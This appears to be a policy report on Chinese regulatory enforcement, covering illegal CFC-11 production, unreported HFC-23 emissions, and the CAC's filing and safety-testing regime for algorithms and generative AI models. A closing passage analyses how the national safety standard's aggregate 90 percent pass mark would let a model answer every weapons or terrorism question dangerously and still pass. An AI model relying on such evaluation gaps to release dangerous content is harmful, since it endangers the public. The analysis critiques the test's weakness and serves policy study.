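EIA gave the Chinese authorities the names of ten companies in the second half of June 2018 and nine more on 6 July. Five days later the treaty's working group met in Vienna, where EIA handed out its report and the European Union had the emissions added to the agenda. Samoa's delegate said that if large producing countries did not comply, the efforts of small islands "will be wasted". Japan warned that it might struggle to keep paying into the Multilateral Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11.

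On the last day, according to Yang, who attended, China's delegation accused EIA of basing its report on uncorroborated material from social media and asked other countries to condemn "baseless accusations". The delegation said investigators had followed up on all 19 companies and found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, while one was waiting for test results and nine were still under investigation. China accepted the atmospheric study but suggested that scientists could warn the countries concerned before publishing.

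The denial ended on 5 August, when a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in London wrote to The Guardian that investigators had found one foam company using CFC-11 and two illegal plants making it. From August to October the ministry inspected 1,172 companies across all provinces.

When the parties to the treaty met in Quito in November, China described its monitoring of these chemicals as "extremely weak" and invited other countries to a seminar on enforcement. The parties agreed to supply all available data on illegal production and use, as Battesti (2018) reported, and each promised to ensure that its phase-out of CFC-11 would last. The treaty's technical experts told the meeting that they knew of sellers offering CFC-11 online for use in foam, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018).

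The most detailed account of the inspections is China's own, which the treaty secretariat circulated as UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). In the 2018 campaign, inspectors used portable detectors to test some batches from 394 of the 1,172 companies. Laboratories then retested the suspect samples, and the ministry fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about US$33,000.

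Six companies out of 394 is 1.5 percent, whereas 18 of the 25 companies EIA contacted, or 72 percent, had admitted using CFC-11. EIA chose companies it had reason to suspect, which explains some of the difference. But press coverage had also given foam makers weeks to clear their stores before the inspectors came, and the inspectors tested only some batches at each site. A second campaign from June to August 2019 concentrated on 11 provinces and cities. Inspectors visited 656 companies, tested products from 322 and sent samples from 37 of those, or 11 percent, for retesting. The laboratories had not yet confirmed the results when China reported them.

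The ministry also closed gaps in the law and in its equipment. It handed out 30 portable detectors by September 2019, with 20 more to follow, and set up six regional laboratories. Officials wrote standard methods for detecting CFC-11 in foam and in the liquids that foam makers buy, so that test results could be used as evidence. A full technical specification followed in 2021.

The ozone regulation punished production without a quota licence, but the ministry no longer issued licences for CFC-11. A defendant could have argued that the rule covered only chemicals for which licences still existed. In September 2019 the ministry issued a legal opinion that production without a permit includes production of phased-out chemicals. The State Council later added this to the regulation when it raised the penalties.

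Criminal cases were slower. In the first, Minghe Insulation Materials had used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 over three years. An employee received ten months in prison and a fine of 50,000 yuan, according to EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. The company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan and gave up 1.4 million yuan in profits, about US$300,000 altogether.

At US$150 a tonne, Minghe would have saved about US$127,500 on 850 tonnes of CFC-11. On that rough figure, and ignoring the prison term, any company that thought its chance of being caught was below about 40 percent would expect to profit from breaking the law. The results of the 2018 campaign suggest that the chance was much lower. The benefit may also have been larger, because HCFC-141b was scarce as well as expensive.

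### Tonnes seized and tonnes inferred

China reported three illegal plants. The first stood behind a seafood workshop in Dandong, Liaoning province. Inspectors found no production records there. The other two were in Henan province, in idle buildings that belonged to a machinery company and a resin company.

The main raw material for CFC-11 is carbon tetrachloride, and a tonne of it yields about 0.89 tonnes of CFC-11 if nothing is wasted. The last column of the table is an estimate, based on that ratio, of how much more CFC-11 each plant could have made from the carbon tetrachloride inspectors found there.

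| Plant and date | Carbon tetrachloride found | CFC-11 found | CFC-11 the raw material could yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dandong, Liaoning, July 2018 | 145 t | none reported | about 130 t |
| Mengzhou, Henan, July 2018 | 32.6 t | 29.9 t | about 29 t |
| Bo'ai, Henan, May 2019 | about 70 t | 13 t | about 63 t |
| Total | about 248 t | 42.9 t | about 220 t |

Even with all the raw material counted, the three plants account for about 260 tonnes. The rise in emissions was 13,000 tonnes a year, and production must have been higher, because most foam keeps much of its gas for decades. Industry estimates suggest that 4 to 10 percent of CFC-11 escapes during manufacture and 17 to 50 percent of the remainder while workers blow the foam, so about 20 to 55 percent reaches the air early on. Producers would have to make roughly 24,000 to 64,000 tonnes a year for these early losses to add 13,000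 tonnes to annual emissions.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, also accounted for an expected decline in leaks from old foam, which makes the unexplained emissions larger. They estimated unreported production worldwide at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The upper end would be twice what all developing countries reported making at their peak in the late 1990s, so the lower half of the range seems more believable. Even at 25,000 tonnes a year, the 42.9 tonnes that inspectors seized would be about 15 hours of production.

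However, a seizure captures only the stock on site that day, and a plant that sells its product every week will never hold much. The Minghe case is a better guide to how much CFC-11 was unaccounted for. Minghe, a single customer, used almost 20 times as much as inspectors found at all three plants, so one or more suppliers had made at least 850 tonnes.

The scientists who traced the emissions told Inside Climate News in May 2019 that the two plants found by then could not explain them. In its later briefing *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, EIA still thought Chinese enforcement data did not match the scale of the problem. There may have been many more workshops of the same kind, or a few larger plants that inspectors never found or the government never reported. Or the producers may have shut down before the inspectors arrived, which some chemical evidence supports.

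### The fall in emissions

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about the level of 2008 to 2012. Two separate monitoring networks recorded the change. The other signs of increased emissions also reversed. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres narrowed, and in the autumn of 2019 CFC-11 at Mauna Loa no longer rose and fell with pollution from eastern Asia. The fall came before the pandemic, so the pandemic did not cause it.

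Park and colleagues found that eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019. This was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017, and less than before the illegal production began.

Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, a related refrigerant, can both escape from a plant that makes CFC-11. Emissions of both chemicals in eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This is strong evidence that someone was making CFC-11 in the region, as well as using it, and it suggests that production declined during 2017 and 2018.

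The timing makes it unclear what caused the recovery. In January 2018 the ministry published a document stressing strict controls on these chemicals, but EIA's report and the nationwide inspections came only that summer. If production was already falling in 2017, the inspections did not start the decline. An earlier drop would also help explain why inspectors found so little, although EIA's conversations show that foam makers were still using CFC-11 in mid-2018, perhaps from stock. Montzka's team thinks that tighter enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, probably caused the fall. That is plausible for the steep drop in 2019, when exposure and inspections had made the trade much riskier.

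Nobody has traced the rest of the global rise, and UNEP blames gaps in the monitoring network. Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30 percent of the decline in 2019, so other regions probably contributed, but the margin of error allows them a share anywhere from 10 to 70 percent. The missing emissions could have come from other countries or from parts of China too far from the Korean and Japanese stations. Some might also have come from foam makers abroad who bought Chinese mixtures, in which case Chinese firms would have produced the gas.

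Much of the illegal CFC-11 has not escaped yet. Park's team estimates that foam and other products in eastern China hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. This gas will leak out for decades, whatever the ministry does now. The effect on the ozone layer should be small as long as production has stopped.

### What the quota could not reach

The CFC quota had worked on the producers it covered. The illegal plants inspectors found were new, small and hidden. Their owners had never applied for a quota, so the ministry could not punish them by cutting one, and national totals did not include their output. China's reports of almost no production may well have been accurate for every company the ministry knew about.

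A permit system gives officials the best information about companies that apply for permits. Finding the others requires looking for traces they leave unintentionally. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty finding a developer that never submitted a model for review.

After 2018 the ministry focused on carbon tetrachloride, a point in the supply chain with fewer companies to watch. Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, had publicly recommended controlling it. Only 16 Chinese companies produced the chemical, as a by-product of making others, and they could legally sell it as feedstock. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all 16 plants in two-week shifts, 320 people by the end of September. It also ordered the companies to install meters that report their output online. Monitoring 16 plants is much easier than testing barrels at 3,500 foam makers, but it would miss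 any plant set up in secret.

Licensed companies had their own reasons to help. Illegal production threatened the legal industry's reputation, and cheap CFC-11 took customers from companies that sold permitted chemicals. Ten producers of HCFC-22 set up a hotline and a fund that pays 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity. Quota holders are therefore useful informants about unlicensed producers, but they have less reason to report their own violations.

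Foreign scientists and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), detected the breach before any Chinese agency or the treaty's own institutions announced it. Emissions rose after 2012, but the world didn't learn of it until 2018, partly because a change in a long-lived gas takes years to stand out from the background. Air samples showed that someone had broken the rules and roughly where. EIA learned who was using the gas, and why, by calling foam makers.

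In May 2019, after the emissions had been mapped to two provinces, Stephen Montzka said the Chinese government had "less wiggle room" to report that it had looked and found nothing. China had already changed course by then, and by September the minister, Li Ganjie, was promising "zero tolerance", according to the South China Morning Post's *'New challenges' for China in crackdown on ozone-destroying chemicals*. The ministry even invited EIA to its events.

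The treaty imposed no penalty. Yang concludes that China's openness after the first denial helped it avoid a formal finding of responsibility. The pressure came from publicity and perhaps money, since in Vienna Japan had linked the problem to its contributions to the Fund, and China was the Fund's largest recipient.

In 2019 the parties asked their scientific panel to identify gaps in atmospheric monitoring. China planned its own network, with measurements to begin in 2022. Progress on the international network was slow. In 2024, six years after the discovery, the parties approved US$400,000 to assess where new stations might go.

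## HFC-23 and the tightened chemical permits of 2024 to 2026

After the CFC-11 case, China overhauled its chemical permits in two steps. The State Council's amended regulation took effect on 1 March 2024, and a ministry circular setting out each company's duties followed on 1 March 2026. The new rules cover much more of the supply chain. They also apply to HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product and that has proved much harder to control.

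### Who needs a quota and who only files

The circular replaces separate notices on HCFCs and on carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. According to *China Introduces New Regulations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, a company needs a production quota to make a listed chemical for a controlled use, such as refrigeration, or as feedstock to sell to others. A company that makes feedstock only for its own products may not sell any of it. Sales matter because a buyer could divert exempt feedstock to a use that counts toward the treaty's limit.

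Few users need a quota. Those that do are mainly HCFC users above the 100-tonne threshold with verified records of use from 2009–2010. Most others, including feedstock users and air-conditioner makers, file with the city's environment office, while recyclers and companies that destroy the chemicals file with the province.

Foam makers that buy ready-mixed liquids must file too. The rules for these liquids address a weakness that the CFC-11 case exposed. Sellers must label each mixture with the controlled chemicals in it, their proportions, the date and the supplier, and the label must stay legible for the product's lifetime. An inspector who finds a suspicious barrel can now trace it to a named company. Because labels can be false, city offices must also have detection equipment.

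Producers, sellers and users report their figures online every quarter. More than 50,000 companies are now in the system, according to *China übertrifft Ziele zur Eindämmung von Treibhausgasen* (陈, 2026), which quotes a vice-minister, Xu Bijiu.

### Applications, monitors and fines

A producer applying for its first quota must submit its business licence, an environmental impact approval and an acceptance report. It must also describe its site, equipment, technical staff, production record and rules for handling the chemicals. Officials grant the environmental approval before construction, and the acceptance report records whether the finished plant has the required pollution controls. A plant therefore needs environmental clearance before the ministry will consider giving it a quota.

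Companies renewing a quota submit only a form and details of any changes. The ministry reviews a plant's paperwork most fully when the plant first applies. After that, officials depend on inspections, monitors and the company's own reports.

The circular keeps the ministry's 2019 requirement that carbon tetrachloride producers have automatic monitors. It extends the requirement to companies that use more than 1,500 tonnes of the chemical a year as feedstock, so officials can compare what large buyers receive with what producers supply.

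The amended regulation, which took effect in 2024, raised the top fine for unlicensed production fivefold. The fine for failing to file is at most about US$2,800, which alone poses little threat to a small foam maker. Under the circular, inspectors must also look for falsified data and missing monitors, and promptly refer suspected crimes to the judicial authorities.

Export checks have grown as well. Dong reports that officials approved 22,664 import and export applications in 2024, covering about 523,000 tonnes. They checked 2,702 shipments through an international system in which both trading countries confirm a deal before it goes ahead. They rejected 39, totalling 495 tonnes.

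The repaired controls on the older chemicals seem to be holding. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 6,814 new atmospheric measurements to fill a gap in the evidence after 2020. Because CFC-12 can escape from plants that make CFC-11, the continued decline in its emissions is evidence against a large return to illegal production.

### The 2026 quotas

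The ministry set total HCFC production at 151,411 tonnes for 2026, down from 163,573 in 2025, according to CHEAA. HCFC-22, now used mainly to service existing air conditioners, accounts for 146,063 tonnes. The quota for HCFC-141b, the foam-blowing agent whose scarcity had made CFC-11 attractive, is zero.

Each tonne of HCFC-22 counts as 0.055 weighted tonnes under the treaty, so the HCFC-22 quota comes to about 8,030 weighted tonnes. The other HCFCs add at most about 350. The total of roughly 8,400 is well below the 9,460 weighted tonnes that the treaty has allowed since 2025.

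The treaty's next cut is in 2030, when developing countries must end nearly all controlled HCFC production. The 2026 reduction follows China's own timetable, which bans HCFCs in polyurethane and polystyrene foam and in industrial cleaning from 1 July 2026, according to Enviliance's *China launches national implementation plan on fulfilling the Montreal Protocol*. Removing a popular blowing agent could tempt foam makers to cheat again, so the ban will be an early test of the new filing and labelling rules.

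The HFC quota rose from 791,882 to 797,845 tonnes. This can still be consistent with the treaty, which froze China's HFC production at a baseline from 2024 and requires the first cut, of 10 percent, in 2029. The treaty measures HFCs by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The main increases, in HFC-134a, HFC-245fa and HFC-32, add about 8.4 million of these tonnes. Cuts to other HFCs remove about 7.3 million, mostly through 1,255 fewer tonnes of HFC-143a, which warms the climate three times as much per tonne as HFC-134a. The net increase is about 1.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

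CHEAA says the larger quota was meant to ease shortages, because the price of HFC-32, the main refrigerant in new Chinese home air conditioners, had risen steadily for two years. The ministry can raise quotas like this in response to the market as long as it stays under the treaty's ceiling.

Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, China's HFC production has been 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below baseline since the country accepted the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world HFC production peaked in 2023. But these figures cover only the HFCs that companies make on purpose.

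### A by-product that no quota can limit

HFC-23 forms when plants make HCFC-22 from chloroform and some of the molecules take on one fluorine atom too many. Plants generate 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, and the gas lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere. It has a few uses, such as etching computer chips, but these consume only a small part of what the plants generate.

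Production quotas limit only what companies intend to make, so they don't cover HFC-23 generated as a by-product of making HCFC-22. The ministry could reduce HFC-23 indirectly by allowing less HCFC-22, but the national ceiling excludes HCFC-22 used as feedstock, which is most of the output. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), from the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, estimates that China generated about 19,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, 79 percent of the world total. At the world average of about 2 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, that implies China made more than 900,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, over six times the 2026 quota.

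The Kigali Amendment therefore regulates what happens to the gas after it forms. Countries must destroy it "to the extent practicable". The treaty does not define that phrase, as the head of its secretariat confirmed in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*. Projects paid for by the Multilateral Fund must limit a plant's emissions of the gas to 0.1 percent of the weight of its main product.

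China's 2026 circular forbids plants from venting HFC-23 directly. They must destroy the gas with an approved technology unless they use it for a permitted purpose. They must also write a monitoring plan, take standard measurements, report periodically and repair leaks, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*.

A plant's emissions depend on how consistently it does this:

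HFC-23 emitted = HCFC-22 made × HFC-23 generated per tonne × share not destroyed or used

Suppose a plant makes 50,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and generates 2 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, or 1,000 tonnes a year. If it destroys 99.8 percent of the HFC-23, it emits 2 tonnes a year. If the incinerator stops for one day and the operator vents the gas, the plant emits another 2.7 tonnes, more than in the rest of the year combined. Eighteen days of venting would bring its annual emissions to about the Fund's limit.

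The ministry can check a quota against a year's production and sales, but those figures would not show that an incinerator had been off. China could redesign its permits after the CFC-11 case to cover more companies and transactions, but emissions that depend on how a plant runs each day still have to be measured. A limit on how companies operate AI models after release would raise the same problem.

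### What China reported and what scientists measured

From 1995 to 2014, the global HFC-23 emissions that scientists inferred from atmospheric measurements differed from those expected from reports by an average of only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year. From 2003, industrialised countries paid for equipment to destroy HFC-23 in developing countries under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that verified the destruction.

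China then reported that its HCFC-22 plants abated (destroyed or used) 45 percent of their HFC-23 in 2015, 93 percent in 2016, 98 percent in 2017 and 99.8 percent in 2018, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024). Given the measures in China and India, world emissions should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) found that they rose instead, in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*.

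The Gosan station in South Korea, which helped trace the CFC-11, also measures HFC-23. Adam and colleagues used its readings to estimate emissions from eastern China. The table compares these estimates with the national totals that China reported to the Ozone Secretariat.

| Year | Reported, all of China (tonnes) | Measured, eastern China only (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 48 | 6,000 ± 700 |
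| 2021 | 1,090 | 4,600 ± 500 |
| 2022 | 637 | 4,900 ± 700 |
| 2023 | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 |

The reported total rose more than twentyfold in 2021 while measured emissions fell, so the jump probably came from a change in how China counted. In 2023 the measured figure was about six times the reported one, even though it left out emissions too far from Gosan to be detected there. The 4,700-tonne difference warms the climate as much as about 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. By comparison, the net increase in the 2026 HFC quota is equivalent to less than 80 tonnes of HFC-23.

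China's figures for 2023 imply that it kept about 95 percent of its HFC-23 out of the air. If all the HFC-23 measured over eastern China came from HCFC-22 plants, the true share was at most about 71 percent. Other sources may have emitted some of it, but they would have to be very large for the reported figure to be right.

Chinese plants are destroying a lot of HFC-23. World emissions in 2023 were about half what they would have been if HCFC-22 producers had vented all their HFC-23. Emissions from eastern China peaked at 8,000 tonnes in 2019, and their decline since then accounts for about 80 percent of the global decline to 2023. The Kigali Amendment's HFC-23 rules took effect during this period, so they may have helped.

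The official figures still don't match the measured emissions. Xu said that China had destroyed 17,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year over the past five years. Adding the 5,600 tonnes of emissions that scientists measured in 2023 gives 22,600 tonnes, but Chinese plants reported generating only about 19,200 that year. Some of the gas may come from elsewhere, or plants may be generating more, or destroying less, than they report.

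### The unexplained 10,000 tonnes

The newest figures are in *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. World HFC-23 emissions were 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024. Emissions reported by countries, plus the panel's estimates for every other known source, total 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes a year, which leaves about 10,000 tonnes a year unexplained.

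The panel looked for HFC-23 sources that might be missing from the reports. Factories that turn HCFC-22 into the ingredients of non-stick plastics may emit 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Waste and product streams leaving HCFC-22 plants may add 10 to 1,000 tonnes. Some newer refrigerants break down into HFC-23 in the air, but this adds less than about 200 tonnes. Chip-making, fire protection and very cold refrigeration add roughly 100 tonnes each. Even together, these sources could not explain the gap, and the panel questions whether countries' reports are complete.

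Adam and colleagues conclude that countries have probably continued to under-report emissions from HCFC-22 production, but they do not rule out that another source is much larger than anyone thinks.

The timing suggests under-reporting, because the gap opened in 2015, just after the verified payments ended and as reported destruction began to rise. But the timing doesn't show which plants vented the gas.

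China is responsible for only part of the global gap. Eastern China accounted for 40 ± 10 percent of it in 2023, and a 2024 IGSD policy brief cites a range of 18 to 55 percent for China's unreported emissions in 2015–2022. No monitoring station can check emissions from Russia or from India, which reports zero emissions from its HCFC-22 plants. Western China is also largely out of range.

These measurements provide little evidence of the new permits' effect. The estimates for eastern China stop in 2023, before the amended regulation took effect. Global emissions did not fall noticeably in 2024, the regulation's first year, and no published measurements yet cover the period since the 2026 circular.

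### Checking the plants

The circular requires plants to use a new technical standard, HJ 1420-2025, to calculate and report HFC-23 emissions. Common rules should help, because TEAP found that countries don't explain their methods well enough to be sure they count the same things. In 2024 China reported an average of about 41 tonnes per facility, the United States about 6 and the European Union less than 1. TEAP could not fully explain such differences.

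However, the standard covers only plants that make HCFC-22, and the companies supply the measurements. China's plan for 2025 to 2030 calls for automatic monitors at plants that generate large amounts of by-products, but the circular specifically requires them only for carbon tetrachloride. Extending them to HFC-23 vents and incinerators would give inspectors data from the days between their visits.

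Chinese scientists already collect some independent evidence. Readings from a station in Guangzhou between mid-2021 and mid-2023 put eastern China's HFC-23 emissions at 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes a year, consistent with the Korean results. Researchers have also estimated emissions using measurements from stations at Lin'an in the east and Shangdianzi in the north. The Changdao station, near much of the fluorochemical industry, provided data for a study of other HFCs, according to IIR's *China’s HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*. The stations cover different areas, and scientists cannot simply add their results to get a national total.

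The treaty's parties have responded mainly by asking for more information. In 2024 they asked their expert panels to update the figures and invited countries to explain their methods. China was one of five parties that did so, according to the Ozone Secretariat. A year later, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/2* requested another update and invited countries to investigate their own sources and report how much HFC-23 they had generated, captured, destroyed and stored.

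In November 2026 the parties met again in Kigali. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements but did not require it. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions the present network does not cover, but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries.

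## The CAC's algorithm and generative-model filings

China's internet regulator, the CAC, uses AI filings to examine services that reach the Chinese public, mainly for the content they show people. Unlike China's chemical quotas, the filings set no numerical limit. Since March 2022 companies have had to file the algorithms that recommend content online. In 2023 the CAC added a much stricter review for generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video.

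### The algorithm registry

The 2022 rules cover algorithms that choose or rank what people see, such as a feed of short videos. Under an early draft, the CAC alone would have administered the rules, but the final version added other regulators, as Toner, Creemers and Webster note in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "the capacity for social mobilisation", which means roughly that it could shape opinion or get people to act together. An older CAC rule lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and any other service that gives the public a place to express opinions or can mobilise people. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, two lawyers at the firm Guantao advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because almost any information service for the public might count.

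The filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, so the drafters seem to have intended companies to report the service without needing permission first. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, lists four documents: a signed pledge, a description of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment, and the text the company plans to publish.

The public part of the filings contains little detail. The CAC released the first thirty entries in August 2022, and most were a single page with six short answers. According to the entry for "hot search" on the social network Weibo, the algorithm adds up scores for searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du (2022) point out in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that an outsider could have guessed this.

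Companies tell the CAC more than they tell the public. Sheehan and Du studied screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that, on the form, the CAC asks for the name and source of every dataset used in training and whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Companies also upload a safety self-assessment as a PDF, which stays confidential. Officials don't appear to get the code or direct access to the algorithm, and they may have trouble judging the information they do get. At one reported meeting, ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

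Regulators first respond to a company's failure to file with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses to correct it, or the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to the penalty article reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The top fine is about US$14,000, a fiftieth of the maximum fine for making ozone-depleting chemicals without a licence.

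In late 2022 another set of rules extended the same duty to "deep synthesis", which covers most software for generating or altering text, images, sound and video. The rules distinguish companies that serve the public from those that supply the technology to other businesses, so Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

### A stricter filing for generative models

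The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The legal database AGORA has a translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Like the 2022 rules, Article 17 applies to providers of services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. They must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 procedure. On its own, Article 17 seems to require the same short report after launch.

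A pseudonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes the filing procedure, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers who guided companies through it between 2023 and mid-2024 (Bit Wise, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*). The ordinary algorithm filing was largely a formality. For products aimed at the public, the authorities then opened a second filing in which they tested the model themselves, often several times, before it could go online. No published rule explained this second filing. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later", one lawyer said. In 2026 lawyers at Fangda Partners still told clients that generative products need both filings (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

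An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed can instead register with a local CAC office, which is a lighter process. A company that fine-tunes an open-source model counts as a developer and must file the fine-tuned model.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm filing | Public recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | The CAC's online system | Within ten working days after launch |
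| Generative-model filing | Public services that run on a company's own or modified model | Provincial CAC office, then the central CAC | Before launch; usually two to five months |
| Registration | Public applications that call a filed model | Local CAC office | Usually two to three months |

The processing times are from *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. They vary a good deal between cases.

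Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing anything. Qian lists military research and overseas operations among the activities outside the system. Services offered only abroad don't need a filing either, although the commerce ministry's export licensing has covered large models since October 2026.

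The measures do not mention publishing a model's weights, and their wording does not clearly cover downloadable weights as a service that generates content. Anyone who then runs the model for the Chinese public still has to file. This gap has mattered less than it might have because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots and have filed for them.

Officials have broader powers once a service is open to the public. Under Article 19, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and give them technical help. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the measures also let the CAC ask other agencies to take technical steps against it, which would usually mean blocking it.

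### The safety test

Companies prepare for the filing using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not legally required, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so applicants have little reason to ignore it. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company were among the many organisations that helped draft it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

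The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected works, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
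| Failures in sensitive uses, such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers |

The checks begin with the training data. A company may not use a website or other source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" material. After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software then checks a tenth of all the data, at least 98 percent of which must be clean.

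For the model itself, the company writes three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank must contain 2,000 questions that might draw out a harmful answer, with at least 50 on each of the 17 types in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

| Test | Smallest allowed bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
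| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe content, graded by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Safe content, graded by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses all sensitive questions. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers, which is harder than blocking keywords. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

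CSET's introduction doubts how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new versions so quickly.

### One model from dossier to listing

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has finished training a chatbot model called Lantern and now wants to offer it to the public.

Its staff first run the tests. Human graders find 62 unsafe answers in 1,000, so 93.8 percent are acceptable, and the software check gives a similar result. Lantern refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer, or 7 percent, which is above the limit. The engineers fine-tune the model and test it again. This time it refuses 12, or 4 percent, and still passes the other tests.

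The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing and then sends a larger dossier to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province. Bit Wise lists five attachments to such a dossier: a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also creates test accounts so that officials can question Lantern directly.

The officials, or contractors working for them, find several answers about modern Chinese history that they dislike. They don't formally reject the application. They tell the company, which retrains the model and submits it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can keep adjusting its model and trying, though some stay stuck in this loop for a long time. (Lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices do their own testing or mainly forward the papers,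 and practice may differ between provinces.)

Lantern passes on the second attempt. The province sends the file to the central CAC, and the model gets a filing number about four months after the application. The public list gives the model's name, developer, province and date. It does not include Lantern's test scores or the officials' objections.

A travel agency later builds an itinerary planner that calls Lantern over the internet. The agency registers the planner with its local CAC office. Under the CAC's rules, it must also show users which filed model the planner uses and the filing number, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

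Lantern and the numbers are invented, but the order of events is real. The CAC first sees a model only after the company has paid to train it.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The 31 risk types do not explicitly include a model helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or escaping human control. China addresses these dangers, to the extent it does, in separate documents on frontier models.

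The test could still include a few such questions. The first group of risks includes content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or breaks other laws, and a cautious company might write questions about nerve agents or malicious software under those headings. The standard doesn't require this, so a company could meet every minimum without asking its model about any pathogen.

The scoring would also let a model get all such questions wrong without failing the test. The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, with no minimum for each type of risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, about 25 will appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model that answers all of them dangerously loses only 2.5 percentage points, so it could fail two more categories of that size and still pass. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable when the usual failure is a biased or defamatory sentence,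 but a single set of working instructions for a weapon could be enough to cause a disaster.

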